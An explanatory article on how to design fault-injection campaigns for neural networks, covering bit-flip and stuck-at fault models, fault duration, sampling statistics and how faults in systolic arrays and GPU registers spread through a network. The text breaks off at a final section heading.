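# Designing fault-injection experiments on neural networks: when faults strike, how long they last, how many there are and where they are placed

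## What is a fault-injection campaign, and what does it measure?

Fault injection tests how a system behaves when its hardware malfunctions. The experimenter deliberately causes an error, for example by changing one stored bit from 0 to 1, and compares the result with the system's error-free output. Engineers have long tested ordinary computers this way. Since about 2017, a growing number of research groups have done the same with neural networks, which now help to drive cars and read medical scans, where a wrong answer can harm people.

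A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's output, which the neurons of the next layer take as input. In a network that classifies images, the last layer has one neuron for each class, and the top prediction is the class whose neuron gives the highest value. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes through a set of examples until the predictions are good. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. A fault can hit a weight, which stays in memory for as long as the network is in use, or a neuron output, which the chip recomputes for every input.

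*Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (Ahmadilivani, 2025) describes the physical causes of faults, which are well known from other electronics. Cosmic radiation produces neutrons, and when one strikes a transistor it sets off a small pulse of current. If the charge exceeds a threshold, the stored bit flips, but the device is not damaged. About 14 such neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour at ground level, and the rate is 228 times higher at an altitude of 10 km. Smaller transistors need less charge to flip, so the error rate of one common type of memory rose six- to sevenfold as manufacturers went from 130-nanometre to 22-nanometre processes. Other faults come from manufacturing defects in the silicon or from ageing, as when the thin oxide layer inside a transistor wears out. A particle strike is the standard example of a transient fault,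 and a worn-out transistor is the standard example of a permanent one. Partial wear can cause an intermittent fault, which comes and goes. Ahmadilivani uses the word "reliability" only for physical causes like these, and leaves deliberate bit flips by attackers and networks' errors on noisy or unusual inputs to other fields.

### The parts of a campaign

Papers on fault injection use words such as "fault", "experiment" and "campaign" loosely, so it helps to define them. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) presents a software tool for injecting faults into spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses over time instead of plain numbers. Almost nothing in the paper's ordering of these terms depends on the pulses, so it works well beyond spiking networks.

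A fault, in this scheme, consists of a fault model, one or more fault sites and a duration. The fault model names the thing that goes wrong and the formula by which it goes wrong. For a "dead" neuron the target is the neuron's output and the formula sets it to zero. For a flipped bit in a weight w, which the tool treats as a number stored in N bits, the formula is

ŵ = Q⁻¹( Q(w) ⊕ 2^b )

where Q converts the weight into its stored form, ⊕ 2^b flips the bit at position b, and Q⁻¹ converts the result back into an ordinary number. The same notation covers several flipped bits at once.

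The fault site is the fault's address in the network. SpikeFI locates a neuron by its layer, its feature map (one of the parallel grids of neurons, also called channels, that make up a convolutional layer) and its two coordinates within that grid. A weight belongs to a connection, so its address is the pair of neurons it connects. The duration covers when the fault becomes active and how long it stays active.

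A fault round is the set of faults present in the network at the same time. The network runs once with all of them in place, which gives one result for the whole group. If accuracy collapses in a round with five faults, the result doesn't show which fault was responsible or whether it took all five. A campaign is the full set of rounds run to answer one question, such as how sensitive the last layer is to dead neurons.

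### One fault round from start to finish

Before injecting any faults, the experimenter does a golden run, feeding the test inputs through the fault-free network and recording the results. SpikeFI stores the output of every layer, not just the last, which saves some computation later. At this stage it also checks the list of planned faults and drops any whose site does not exist.

The tool then injects the fault. In software, a few lines of code run just before or just after a layer runs and overwrite the chosen value. The network then processes the same inputs as in the golden run, which may be all or part of the test set. If the inputs were different, a difference in the results could come from the images instead of the fault.

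Spyrou and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a fault-free accuracy of 97.8%. When one of its ten output neurons is dead, the network can no longer recognise that neuron's digit, and accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points on average. When an output neuron instead fires continuously, the network chooses that neuron's digit for every input, and accuracy falls to about 10%. Both faults can occur at the same site, so a figure for the accuracy lost to "a fault in the output layer" means little unless the fault model is known.

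The last step is restoration, in which the tool saves the results, removes the faults and puts back the original values. If the faults stayed in place, the next round would measure old and new faults together. Some experimenters accumulate faults on purpose, but then they have to define the rounds as cumulative.

Experiments on training need more care with the golden run, because two fault-free trainings of the same network can diverge slightly. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the fault-free training several times in *TrainSDC*, a study of faults in language-model training. They expressed the effect of a fault as a multiple of the largest difference between any two fault-free runs, so a value below one could be ordinary variation.

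### What a flipped bit does to a number

The flipped bit is the most common fault model, and its effect on a value depends enormously on which bit it is. Most of the reason lies in how computers store fractions. The 32-bit floating-point format, which Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, take apart bit by bit in order to rank bits by importance, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Ordinary values follow the formula

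value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2^23)

where E is the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255 and M is the mantissa field read the same way. The mantissa supplies the digits and the exponent supplies the scale.

The weight 0.5 equals 2^(−1), so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and M is 0. A single flip turns it into one of the following, among others:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
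| Sign | −0.5 |
| Exponent bit 7 (the top one) | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Exponent bit 6 | about 2.7 × 10^(−20) |
| Exponent bit 1 | 0.125 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |

The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises E from 126 to 254. The scale factor becomes 2^(254 − 127), or roughly 1.7 × 10^38, which is close to the largest number the format can hold. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by 2^(−24), or about 6 × 10^(−8), which is too small to matter in almost any network.

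Xia and colleagues give the general rule that flipping exponent bit j multiplies the size of a value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The factor is 2 for bit 0, 4 for bit 1 and 2^128 for bit 7. They state the rule for bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in training, but it also applies here because bfloat16 has the same eight exponent bits. In the table, bit 6 held a 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to nothing, while bit 7 held a 0, so flipping it makes the weight enormous.

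The rule holds only if both values are finite, and the exceptions include ordinary values. A weight of exactly 1.0 has E = 127, and flipping the top exponent bit gives 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". The weight becomes infinity, and the same flip turns a weight of 1.5 into "not a number". Zero also has a special code, and flipping its top exponent bit produces 2. Any value smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so a fault there never shrinks the number.

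A bit flip can change a value much less in whole-number formats than in floating-point ones. The largest change a single flip can make to an 8-bit integer is 128 of its 256 levels, which happens when it hits the most significant bit. Two campaigns on the same network can therefore give very different figures just because one stored the weights as floating-point numbers and the other as 8-bit integers.

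### Masked, silent and detected

Even a fault that changes a weight to 1.7 × 10^38 may not affect the result. If the neuron that feeds the weight outputs zero for a given image, the product is zero too. This happens often because many networks set all negative sums to zero.

Ahmadilivani classifies the possible outcomes of a fault with a few yes-or-no tests. If nothing reads the corrupted bit, or if the hardware corrects it, the fault is masked. If the error makes the result wrong and no mechanism detects it, the outcome is silent data corruption. If a mechanism detects the error but cannot repair it, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error. Studies of graphics processors (GPUs) also count all program hangs and machine reboots in this group. Colucci and colleagues get nearly the same classes by asking whether the error can be detected and whether the system can recover from it. They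 concentrate on silent corruption because a crash can at least be noticed and dealt with.

The trouble starts with the word "wrong". A classifier gives a confidence score for every class, and a fault can shift these scores without changing the top prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fault-free network labels an image "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.80, and that with the fault it still says "pedestrian", now with 0.66. Ahmadilivani collects the limits that different research groups have set, and they disagree about this case:

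| Limit in use | Does the example count? |
|---|---|
| The top prediction changes (SDC-1) | No |
| The top class drops out of the five highest (SDC-5) | No |
| Confidence in the top class falls by more than 5% | Yes |
| Confidence in the top class varies by more than 10% (SDC-10%) | Yes |
| Confidence in the top class varies by more than 20% (SDC-20%) | No |

Critical faults are defined differently for other tasks. For networks that label every pixel of an image, one group called a fault critical if it changed more than 1% of the pixels or made a whole class appear or vanish. For object detection in a self-driving car, another group tolerated a fault as long as the network still found every object it had found before and more than 90% of its detections were correct. SpikeFI lets the user set the tolerated drop in accuracy. The dead output neuron described above is critical if that tolerance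 is 5 points but benign if it is 15.

A photo-sorting program and a braking system can reasonably use different limits, so none of these is correct for every application. But a percentage of critical faults is almost meaningless unless the limit is stated, and percentages based on different limits can't be compared.

The result also depends on whether a campaign compares predictions with the golden run or with the true labels. Suppose a fault changes 40 of 10,000 predictions, 20 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, so a campaign that reports accuracy loss records no effect, while one that compares each prediction with the golden run records 40 corruptions. Some studies put the changes from wrong to right in a separate class and call them beneficial or benign errors.

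Once the limit is fixed, the campaign measures the share of injected faults whose effects exceed it. If 30 of 1,000 faults do, the result is 3%, meaning that a fault of this kind has about a 3% chance of doing harm if it occurs. The campaign does not measure how often such faults occur. That rate has to come from another source, such as the chip's manufacturer or a radiation test.

### What the field has counted so far

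*A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods*, by Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2023), is the broadest survey of this work and also appears as a chapter in Ahmadilivani's thesis. The reviewers selected 242 papers by title and abstract, then narrowed them to 139, all published between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 125 (about 90%) use fault injection alone, 11 calculate from a network's structure which of its parts matter most, and three combine the two methods. Nearly all of the 139 deal with convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

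Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, also conclude from the review that the prevailing method focuses on silent corruption, while hangs, crashes and deadlocks remain understudied. However, most of the GPU studies in the review do have a class for hangs and reboots. Ahmadilivani's own list of open problems includes a closely related gap. Very few papers examine the control part of an accelerator, the circuitry that determines which operation happens next, and a fault there can easily stall the whole machine.

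There is some evidence that the gap matters. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and others, who injected stuck-at faults into an accelerator on a programmable chip while it ran four different networks. Most of the failures were stalls, timeouts and early terminations rather than losses in accuracy. The experiment covered only one design, and the balance may well differ in others. Still, a campaign that counted only wrong predictions would have missed most of these failures and overstated the hardware's reliability.

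### How close to the hardware the injection happens

One reason for the imbalance is that most of the injection studies in the review change numbers in a software model of the network, without modeling the chip underneath. A changed weight gives a wrong sum but seldom causes a hang. Colucci and colleagues, who inject only into weights and neuron outputs, say that their approach does not cover failures of control logic.

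At the application level, the experimenter edits the network inside a machine-learning library such as PyTorch. This is by far the fastest option. The demonstrations of SpikeFI ran 189,956 fault rounds in about three and a half days. It is also the least realistic, and Ahmadilivani calls its results inaccurate for real hardware. Spyrou and colleagues consider its independence from any particular chip design an advantage, because the conclusions tend to be more general. Both views have merit, because a flipped bit in a stored weight is much the same in software as in memory, but a broken adder or a stuck control signal has no obvious software equivalent.

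At the level of machine instructions, the network runs on a real processor while a tool corrupts the registers and memory values that the program's instructions use. NVIDIA's SASSIFI does this for GPUs and is the most used tool of its kind in the review. Because the program runs on a real chip, rounds are much faster than in a circuit simulation, and the program can actually crash. These tools cannot corrupt circuits that no instruction can address, and each type of processor needs its own tool.

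At the level of the circuit description, the experimenter simulates the code from which engineers build the chip, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), and can flip any signal, including control signals. This is far more realistic but very slow. Sotiropoulos and colleagues studied a network that filters collision data for the Belle II particle-physics experiment, in a design with 211,245 signals. They estimated that one run for each signal would take about 488 days in total, even with many simulations in parallel. SpikeFI completed roughly as many runs in three and a half days, though the networks and machines differ too much for an exact comparison. Simulating single gates or transistors takes even longer.

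A few groups put the finished chip into a beam of neutrons or protons instead. No method is more realistic, but the beam determines how many faults occur and where, and the experimenter can see little of how they spread.

### The choices that remain

*TreeFI* (2026), a method for picking which faults to inject, starts from the observation that the effect of a fault depends on where and when it occurs. So an experimenter who has settled on a fault model, a limit for "critical" and a level of injection still has most of the design to decide:

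- When does the fault strike? It can be there before training begins, arrive while training is under way, or hit the finished network, and during inference it can come early or late in the computation.
- How long does it last? It may spoil a single operation, part of one input, or every input from then on.
- How many faults are present at once? *TreeFI* keeps to one flipped bit at a time, as is common in studies that sample faults at random. Others inject a fixed number together, or set a bit error rate and let chance decide the number.
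- Where do they go? The experimenter chooses between weights and neuron outputs, then a layer, a position and a bit, and can name the sites one by one or draw them at random.
- In what order do the rounds follow one another? Each can start from the restored network, each can add new faults to those of the round before, or the series can sweep through every position of a layer in turn.

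## What changes when an injected fault is permanent instead of transient?

The cause of a fault and the wrong value it leaves behind can last for very different lengths of time. A particle strike is over almost at once, but if it flips a bit in a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until something rewrites the memory, which may not happen until the program next loads the network. If the strike flips a bit in a neuron's output instead, it usually affects the result for only one input, because the chip overwrites the value when it processes the next one. If a memory cell is worn out, the cause remains, and rewriting the cell doesn't help.

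| What the fault hits | Brief cause, such as a particle strike | Lasting cause, such as a bit stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | Wrong for every input until the memory is rewritten | Wrong for every input, even after rewriting, if the correct bit is 0 |
| Neuron output | Wrong for one input | Wrong for each input where the correct bit is 0 |

A flipped weight is therefore a transient fault with a lasting effect.

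In practice, engineers also tell the two kinds of fault apart by rewriting the memory. For *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory*, Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues analysed error logs from two American supercomputers, Cielo and Jaguar. Both machines had a scrubber, a circuit that goes through the memory and corrects the errors it finds. They counted a fault as permanent if it remained after a scrub. This count includes intermittent faults, which appear only under certain conditions such as high temperature, because the logs can't distinguish them from faults that give a wrong value every time.

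On Cielo, transient and permanent faults each averaged 20 per billion hours of memory chip operation. On Jaguar, the averages were 27 for transient faults and 33 for permanent ones. The permanent rate fell quickly as the machines aged while the transient rate stayed roughly constant, so transient faults became more common on Cielo in about its fourteenth month of production. A fault-injection campaign that covers only one kind can miss about half of the faults in memory like this.

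### One word, several durations

In software experiments, "permanent" usually means that a fault outlasts some unit of the experiment, but the unit varies. Spyrou and colleagues, who study spiking networks, call a fault permanent by default if it is active for the whole input sample, and transient if it is active for only part of it. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022), a study of object detection, calls a bit flip transient if it lasts for one image, and reserves "permanent" for stuck-at faults that persist across many images. A fault that lasts for exactly one input is therefore permanent in the first study and transient in the second. The difference makes some sense because a spiking network's input is a recording that runs for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough for a fault to appear and disappear. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection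 for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) uses layers as the unit, and its persistent faults, which represent ageing, corrupt several successive layers.

The terms "transient" and "permanent" are most confusing when applied to faults in stored weights. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) and *AFarePart* (2025) both call bit flips in weights transient, which fits their cause, and *AFarePart* excludes stuck-at defects from its scope. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) injects stuck-at faults into weights and calls them permanent. It justifies this partly by the effect of radiation-induced flips, which accumulate in memory because weights are read-only during inference. *TensorFI* (2020), which presents an injection tool for TensorFlow, assumes that a transient fault does not reappear when the same operation runs again and does not reach any stored state. A flipped weight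 meets neither condition. To compare two campaigns, a reader therefore needs to know how many inputs each fault stayed in place for, not just its label.

### How each kind looks in code

For a transient fault, the program undoes the change after one input or even sooner. SpikeFI can restrict the change to a window of time within one input. If the fault multiplies a weight w by a factor ρ between times t₁ and t₂, the faulty weight is

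ŵ(t) = ρ · w if t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, and w otherwise.

A stuck-at fault needs a different formula from a bit flip. With Q(w) again standing for the stored form of the weight and b for the bit position, the three cases are:

- bit flip: Q(w) ⊕ 2^b
- stuck-at-1: Q(w) OR 2^b
- stuck-at-0: Q(w) AND NOT 2^b

The flip always changes the bit, while the stuck-at formulas set it to 1 or to 0 and so change nothing when it already has that value.

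Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, explain why weights and neuron outputs also need different code. The tool can edit weights before the run because they already exist. A neuron output exists only once the layer has computed it, so the tool has to attach a hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time the layer runs. For a permanent neuron fault, the hook stays in place and forces the bit to the same value on every input. If the hook flips the bit instead, the bit is wrong on every input, whereas a real stuck bit would be right some of the time. If the tool flips the same bit of a stored weight on every pass, every second flip restores the original value and the fault disappears for that pass.

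In PyTorchALFI, a tool by Gräfe and colleagues, a fault's duration depends on where the experimenter puts the line of code that fetches a copy of the network with the next fault in it. Each image gets a new fault if the line is inside the loop over images, while the same fault stays for a batch or an epoch (one pass through the whole test set) if it is outside. The tool generates and saves the full list of faults beforehand, so the experimenter can repeat a run with exactly the same faults, for example to test a protected version of the network. For 1,000 images, the list needs 1,000 faults if each image gets a new one, but only one if the fault lasts for the whole epoch.

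### Half of all stuck-at faults in weights do nothing

The weights of a trained network don't change during inference, so a stuck-at fault in a weight's bit has no effect if the bit already holds the stuck value, and is otherwise equivalent to a bit flip. For example, if the bit is 0, a stuck-at-0 fault changes nothing, while a stuck-at-1 fault gives the same weight as a flip.

Testing stuck-at faults instead of bit flips can halve the reported share of critical faults. Suppose a network has N weight bits, and K of the N possible flips are critical. The critical share in a bit-flip campaign is then K / N. A campaign that tries both stuck-at faults on every bit has 2N faults. N of them change nothing because the bit already holds the stuck value, and K of the others are critical, so the share is K / 2N. With 32,000 bits and 960 critical flips, the flip campaign gives 3% and the stuck-at campaign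 gives 1.5%, though the network is equally fragile in both. This assumes that both campaigns use the same images and the same threshold for "critical". If they sample faults at random, the factor of two holds on average.

Weights don't depend on the input, so *TreeFI* analyses them directly from the stored parameters, without running any images. An experimenter can use the same approach to find and skip the harmless half of a stuck-at list, which contains the faults that fix a bit at the value it already holds. Ruospo and colleagues kept both halves. The first layer of one of their networks has 2,400 weights of 32 bits, which gives 153,600 stuck-at faults at two per bit, and 76,800 of these could not have changed anything.

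Stuck-at-1 faults in a network's weights can do much more harm than stuck-at-0 faults. *The impact of Faults on DNNs* (2021) notes that the weights span such a small range that some bits are the same in all of them. The most important of these is the top exponent bit. It is always 0 when all the weights are below 1, so a stuck-at-0 fault there has no effect, as *CRAFT* (2023) explains. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) found the same pattern in three image classifiers and traced more than 99% of the silent corruptions from single weight flips to this bit. A campaign that injected only stuck-at-0 faults would therefore make such networks look almost invulnerable.

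*CRAFT* also describes a repair that relies on a stuck bit being harmless when it matches the data. If one stuck bit in a block of memory disagrees with the data, the memory can store the whole block inverted so that the stuck bit has the correct value. But any later update of the weights can create a new disagreement. This is one way that even a small change to a model, such as new weights, could change its reliability assessment, as Ruospo and colleagues warn.

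The halving is exact only for weights. A bit of a neuron's output may be 0 for one image and 1 for the next, so both the stuck-at-0 and the stuck-at-1 fault can do harm over a test set. If a fault is considered critical when it spoils the result for at least one image, both may count as critical.

### When many values pass through one faulty bit

A register is a small store inside a chip, and its contents can change every clock cycle. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal, 2018) simulated an accelerator running a network with about 1.5 million weights and injected faults into the registers that hold its inputs, weights and intermediate sums. A permanent fault held a bit at 0 or 1 for the whole inference, while a transient fault flipped it for one random cycle.

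Permanent faults did more damage than transient ones, as one would expect, since they affect more operations. The paper's formula divides the number of weights by the number of multipliers, which gives about 23,300 cycles per image on the standard design with 64 multipliers. (The paper's worked figure of 1,490,944 leaves out the division.) Stuck-at-1 faults did more damage than stuck-at-0 faults because the registers held on average 6.5 times as many zeros as ones. At that ratio, a bit stuck at 1 is wrong for about 87% of the values that pass through it and a bit stuck at 0 for about 13%.

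Fault duration also reversed the ranking of layers by how much harm a fault did. Permanent faults did less harm in layers close to the output, because these layers are small and use the faulty register for fewer cycles. The first layer accounts for 54% of the multiplications and the last for less than 0.1%. Transient faults did more harm close to the output, because fewer later steps could suppress the error. An engineer who could protect only one layer would therefore choose one near the input against permanent faults and one near the output against transient faults.

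These results apply to the registers of one design, and faults in the multipliers and adders create other patterns of error. Salami and colleagues also report the median of 1,000 trials, which is insensitive to rare but very harmful faults. Those faults are often the ones that matter in a safety assessment.

### Images that share a fault

Geissler and colleagues based the duration of each fault on how long the affected memory keeps its data. They reasoned that a program usually loads the weights once, so they kept each weight fault in place for a full set of 1,000 images and tested 500 weight faults this way. Neuron outputs are overwritten for every input, so they drew a new neuron fault for each image and ran 100 sets of 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000 neuron faults.

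The weight experiment has five times as many runs, but it contains much less information about how often a weight fault does harm, because runs that share the same fault are not independent trials. A flip that turns a weight into 10^38 tends to spoil a large share of the images, while a flip in a low mantissa bit will spoil none of them. The first hundred images are enough to tell which kind of fault it is, so the other 900 add little.

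Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview whole households, whose members tend to give similar answers. For M faults with m images each, the effective sample size is

n = M · m / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where r is the correlation between the outcomes of two images that share a fault. If r is 0, sharing a fault makes no difference and all M · m runs count. If r is 1, each fault spoils either all the images or none, and only the M faults count. The denominator comes from the variance of the average, since each outcome varies together with the m − 1 others under the same fault.

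Geissler and colleagues do not report r. With an assumed value of 0.5, their weight experiment gives

n = 500 × 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) = 500,000 / 500.5 ≈ 999

so half a million runs are worth about a thousand independent ones. A value near 0.5 is not far-fetched. If 14% of faults each spoiled a random half of the images and the rest spoiled none, the overall rate would be 7% and r would be about 0.46. Even an r of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample to about 45,500.

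The effect on the margin of error is large. For a corruption rate of 7%, treating the 500,000 runs as independent gives a 95% margin of about 0.07 percentage points, while the effective sample of 999 gives about 1.6 points. More images would hardly help, because n can never exceed M / r, which is 1,000 here. More faults would. With the same number of runs and the same r, 50,000 faults on ten images each would have an effective sample of about 90,900. (How many faults a campaign needs for a given margin is a separate calculation.)

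In the neuron experiment, m is 1, so the formula gives the full 100,000. This figure is slightly too high because the same 1,000 images recur in all 100 sets and some images are more easily misclassified than others.

Keeping a weight fault in place for many images is realistic, but it isn't necessary for estimating the average rate. The effect of a flipped weight on one image doesn't depend on the images before it, so a new weight fault for every image gives the same average with a smaller error. Geissler and colleagues did exactly this in another experiment, with ten repetitions of 10,000 injections over all 32 bits:

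| Network | Silent corruption, weight faults | Silent corruption, neuron faults |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 1.3% |

This design can't show whether a rate of 2% comes from a few faults that ruin the output for every image or from many faults that each ruin it for an occasional image. Telling these apart requires testing each fault on many images.

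### Many faults on few images

Ruospo and colleagues revisit a method that some of them first published in 2019. In each round, they inject one stuck-at fault into a weight and run all the test images. They count a fault as unsafe if it changes the top prediction or shifts its confidence by more than 5%.

They took the opposite approach to Geissler and colleagues, injecting roughly 9,000 faults per layer but using only 37 images for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and seven for Tiny YOLO, which detects objects. They used so few images to limit computing time. LeNet took about 47 milliseconds per digit, so testing its 37,684 faults on 37 images took about 18 hours, and using all 10,000 test images would have taken more than 200 days. With so few images, a single one can influence the result. One of the seven YOLO images, a crowded scene with several horses, produced clearly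 more unsafe faults than the others in every layer. The stated margin of 1% covers the sampling of faults but not of images, and seven images cannot represent what a car's camera sees.

In LeNet, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Ruospo and colleagues say this is the opposite of the trend for transient bit flips, usually called soft errors. They attribute the difference to stuck-at faults in the early layers, which damage the whole process of extracting features from the image.

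The reversal could come from the difference in fault sites, however, and is probably not due to permanence. Each image passes through the network separately, and for any one image a harmful stuck-at weight has the same effect as a flipped weight. The soft-error study used for comparison injected transient faults into the data path, where they spoil individual operations. A wrong weight in a convolutional layer spoils many sums, because the layer applies the same weight at many positions in the image. In Tiny YOLO the contrast mostly disappeared, and only the first convolutional layer stood out. In both networks all the unsafe faults were in exponent bits, which agrees with the bit-flip studies.

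### From single images to video

Duration matters most when the inputs form a sequence in time, such as frames from a car's camera. Qutub and colleagues tested transient faults on separate images and permanent faults on a video, and had to find a suitable measure for each.

Average precision, the standard score for object detection, pools the objects from all the images and proved misleading for faults. With one weight fault per image, the Yolov3 detector's score fell from 89.4% to 34.4% on one dataset. In a similar example, faults altered only 3.2% of the images, but those images contained so many false objects that they lowered the overall score. For another detector, Faster R-CNN, the score hardly changed even when faults made it miss objects. Two other metrics, IVMOD-SDC and IVMOD-DUE, count affected images instead. IVMOD-SDC is the share of images in which the number of false or missed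 objects differs from the golden run and no infinite or "not a number" value appears. IVMOD-DUE is the share in which such a value appears, which a system can detect.

The transient experiments injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into neurons and, separately, into weights, and removed each flip after one image. Silent corruption affected 0.4% to 1.8% of images with neuron faults and 1.5% to 4.2% with weight faults, depending on the detector and dataset. The corruption was often severe. On one dataset, Yolov3 detected an average of 333 additional false objects per corrupted image after a neuron fault and 198 after a weight fault.

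An error in one frame may do no harm, because a car usually has a tracking program that follows objects over time and can filter out something that appears for a thirtieth of a second. For permanent faults, Qutub and colleagues therefore counted only errors that such a program would not filter out. They ran Yolov3 on a street video of 126 frames, about four seconds long, and treated a false object as persistent if it covered the same spot in at least 10 of 15 successive frames. Fifteen frames last half a second, which they estimated to be the critical reaction time.

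The experiments used 1,000 stuck-at faults in neurons and 1,000 in weights. To save time, all were stuck-at-1 faults in exponent bits, because other changes had shown no effect, and the results were then rescaled to all 32 bits. After rescaling, 1.8% of neuron faults and 3% of weight faults produced persistent ghost objects. For ghosts that covered more than 15% of the image, the figures were 0.9% and 2.9%. Real objects persistently went missing much less often.

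Nearly all of the 3% comes from a single bit position. A weight whose top exponent bit was stuck at 1 had a 96% chance of producing a persistent ghost, which typically covered more than 81% of the image. That bit is one of 32, and 96% divided by 32 is 3%. If the campaign had also included stuck-at-0 faults, the overall figure would have been about 1.5%.

The permanent and transient rates are similar but measure different things. The transient rates count images in which the number of false or missed objects changed at all, while the permanent rates count faults that caused lasting errors. Counting each fault once also avoids treating correlated frames as independent samples, and with 1,000 faults the sampling margin around the 3% is about half a point. But every fault was tested on the same four seconds of footage from one street, so the result doesn't show how the rate varies between scenes.

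For weights, the video experiment also represents an ordinary particle strike better than the transient experiment does. The transient experiment removed each flip after one image, which assumes that the memory is rewritten between frames. If the program loads the weights only once, a flip in the top exponent bit persists until the next reload and produces the same ghost object in front of the car as a stuck-at-1 fault.

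## How does one faulty circuit appear inside the network?

A chip has far fewer circuits than a network has operations, so it reuses each multiplier and register many times. In the accelerator that Salami and colleagues simulated, a stuck register bit could affect the computation in about 23,300 cycles per image. One defect in a computing circuit therefore usually produces many wrong numbers in the network, and how the chip divides up the work determines which numbers are wrong.

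### One column of a systolic array

Many accelerators do their multiplications in a systolic array, a grid of small processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock cycle. In one common arrangement, each element holds a weight, multiplies it by an input, adds the product to the sum from the element above and passes the new sum down. Each column therefore computes one output value at a time.

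*FLARE* (2026), a method for locating faulty elements, treats a permanent fault in a weight register as an error e added to the stored weight. If x is the input that reaches the faulty element, the column's sum y becomes

y′ = y + e · x

The same thing happens in every calculation that uses the element. The fault has no effect if x is zero, or if e is zero because the loaded weight already has the stuck value in that bit.

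Suppose the array has 16 rows and 16 columns, and a layer has 64 output channels of 32 × 32 values. The array can compute only 16 channels at a time, so it needs four passes, each with new weights. Matrices in machine learning are typically larger than the array, so the hardware processes them in tiles, as *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) explains. If column 3 is faulty and the chip takes the channels in order, the fault affects channels 3, 19, 35 and 51. Each channel has 1,024 values, so up to 4,096 of the layer's 65,536 outputs are wrong.

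One faulty element in a 16 × 16 array can corrupt 1/16 of a layer's outputs, even though it does only 1/256 of the layer's multiplications. If the layer applies 3 × 3 filters to 64 input channels, each output is a sum of 576 products, which a column of 16 elements adds up in 36 steps. The faulty element computes 36 of those 576 products for every output of its column.

| Fault | Outputs it can change in this layer |
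|---|---|
| Flipped neuron output | 1 |
| Flipped weight in memory | 1,024 (one channel) |
| Stuck bit in one weight register of the array | 4,096 (four channels) |

The stuck register also affects every other layer that runs on the array. An experimenter could imitate the fault in software by corrupting all four channels, but would first need to know how the chip assigns channels to columns.

### One register of a GPU

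A GPU runs thousands of threads, which are copies of a small program working on different data. Its streaming multiprocessors run the threads in groups called thread blocks and give each thread its own registers. When a block finishes, the next one uses the same physical registers, so a faulty register affects the corresponding thread in block after block.

A group at the Politecnico di Torino has studied permanent GPU faults in a series of papers. In *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022), Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues adapted NVBitFI, an NVIDIA tool that adds code to a program's machine instructions. The experimenter specifies a multiprocessor, a thread, a register, a bit and the value at which the bit is stuck. After every instruction that writes to that register, the tool inserts a routine that forces the bit to the stuck value. This keeps the fault active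 for the whole inference. To simulate a faulty arithmetic unit, the tool has to corrupt every kind of instruction that uses the unit.

They injected 16,000 faults into the ten most used registers and 29,000 into arithmetic units. The results for LeNet were:

| Faulty part | Crash or hang | Wrong prediction | Changed scores only | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, Jetson Nano | 74.8% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
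| Registers, RTX 3060 Ti | 64.1% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Integer unit | 24.8% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 66.6% |
| Floating-point unit | 4.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 91.6% |
| Special function unit | 16.9% | 10.4% | 3.0% | 69.7% |

Crashes are common because the registers also hold thread numbers and memory addresses, and a wrong address usually stops the program. The Jetson Nano does worse because all its thread blocks run on a single multiprocessor, while the RTX 3060 Ti has 38. The researchers say the figures for the arithmetic units are probably too low because the experiments flipped only one bit in each result.

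A faulty unit can even affect several results of one instruction. In *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025) extended the method to tensor cores, which multiply small matrices. One tensor-core instruction on the GPU they modelled takes four cycles on the same hardware, so a fault at the core's output corrupts four values in one thread. They also injected faults into predicate registers, whose bits control whether a thread executes or skips an instruction. A stuck bit there makes the thread take the wrong branch of the program, which usually crashes the GPU.

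That study covered ten networks and more than 160,000 faults. Faults in integer multiply-add instructions reduced accuracy by as much as 80%, compared with 20% for faults in either the floating-point equivalent or tensor cores. The network's own arithmetic is mostly floating-point, so much of the risk comes from the integer operations that support it.

### Register faults against weight faults

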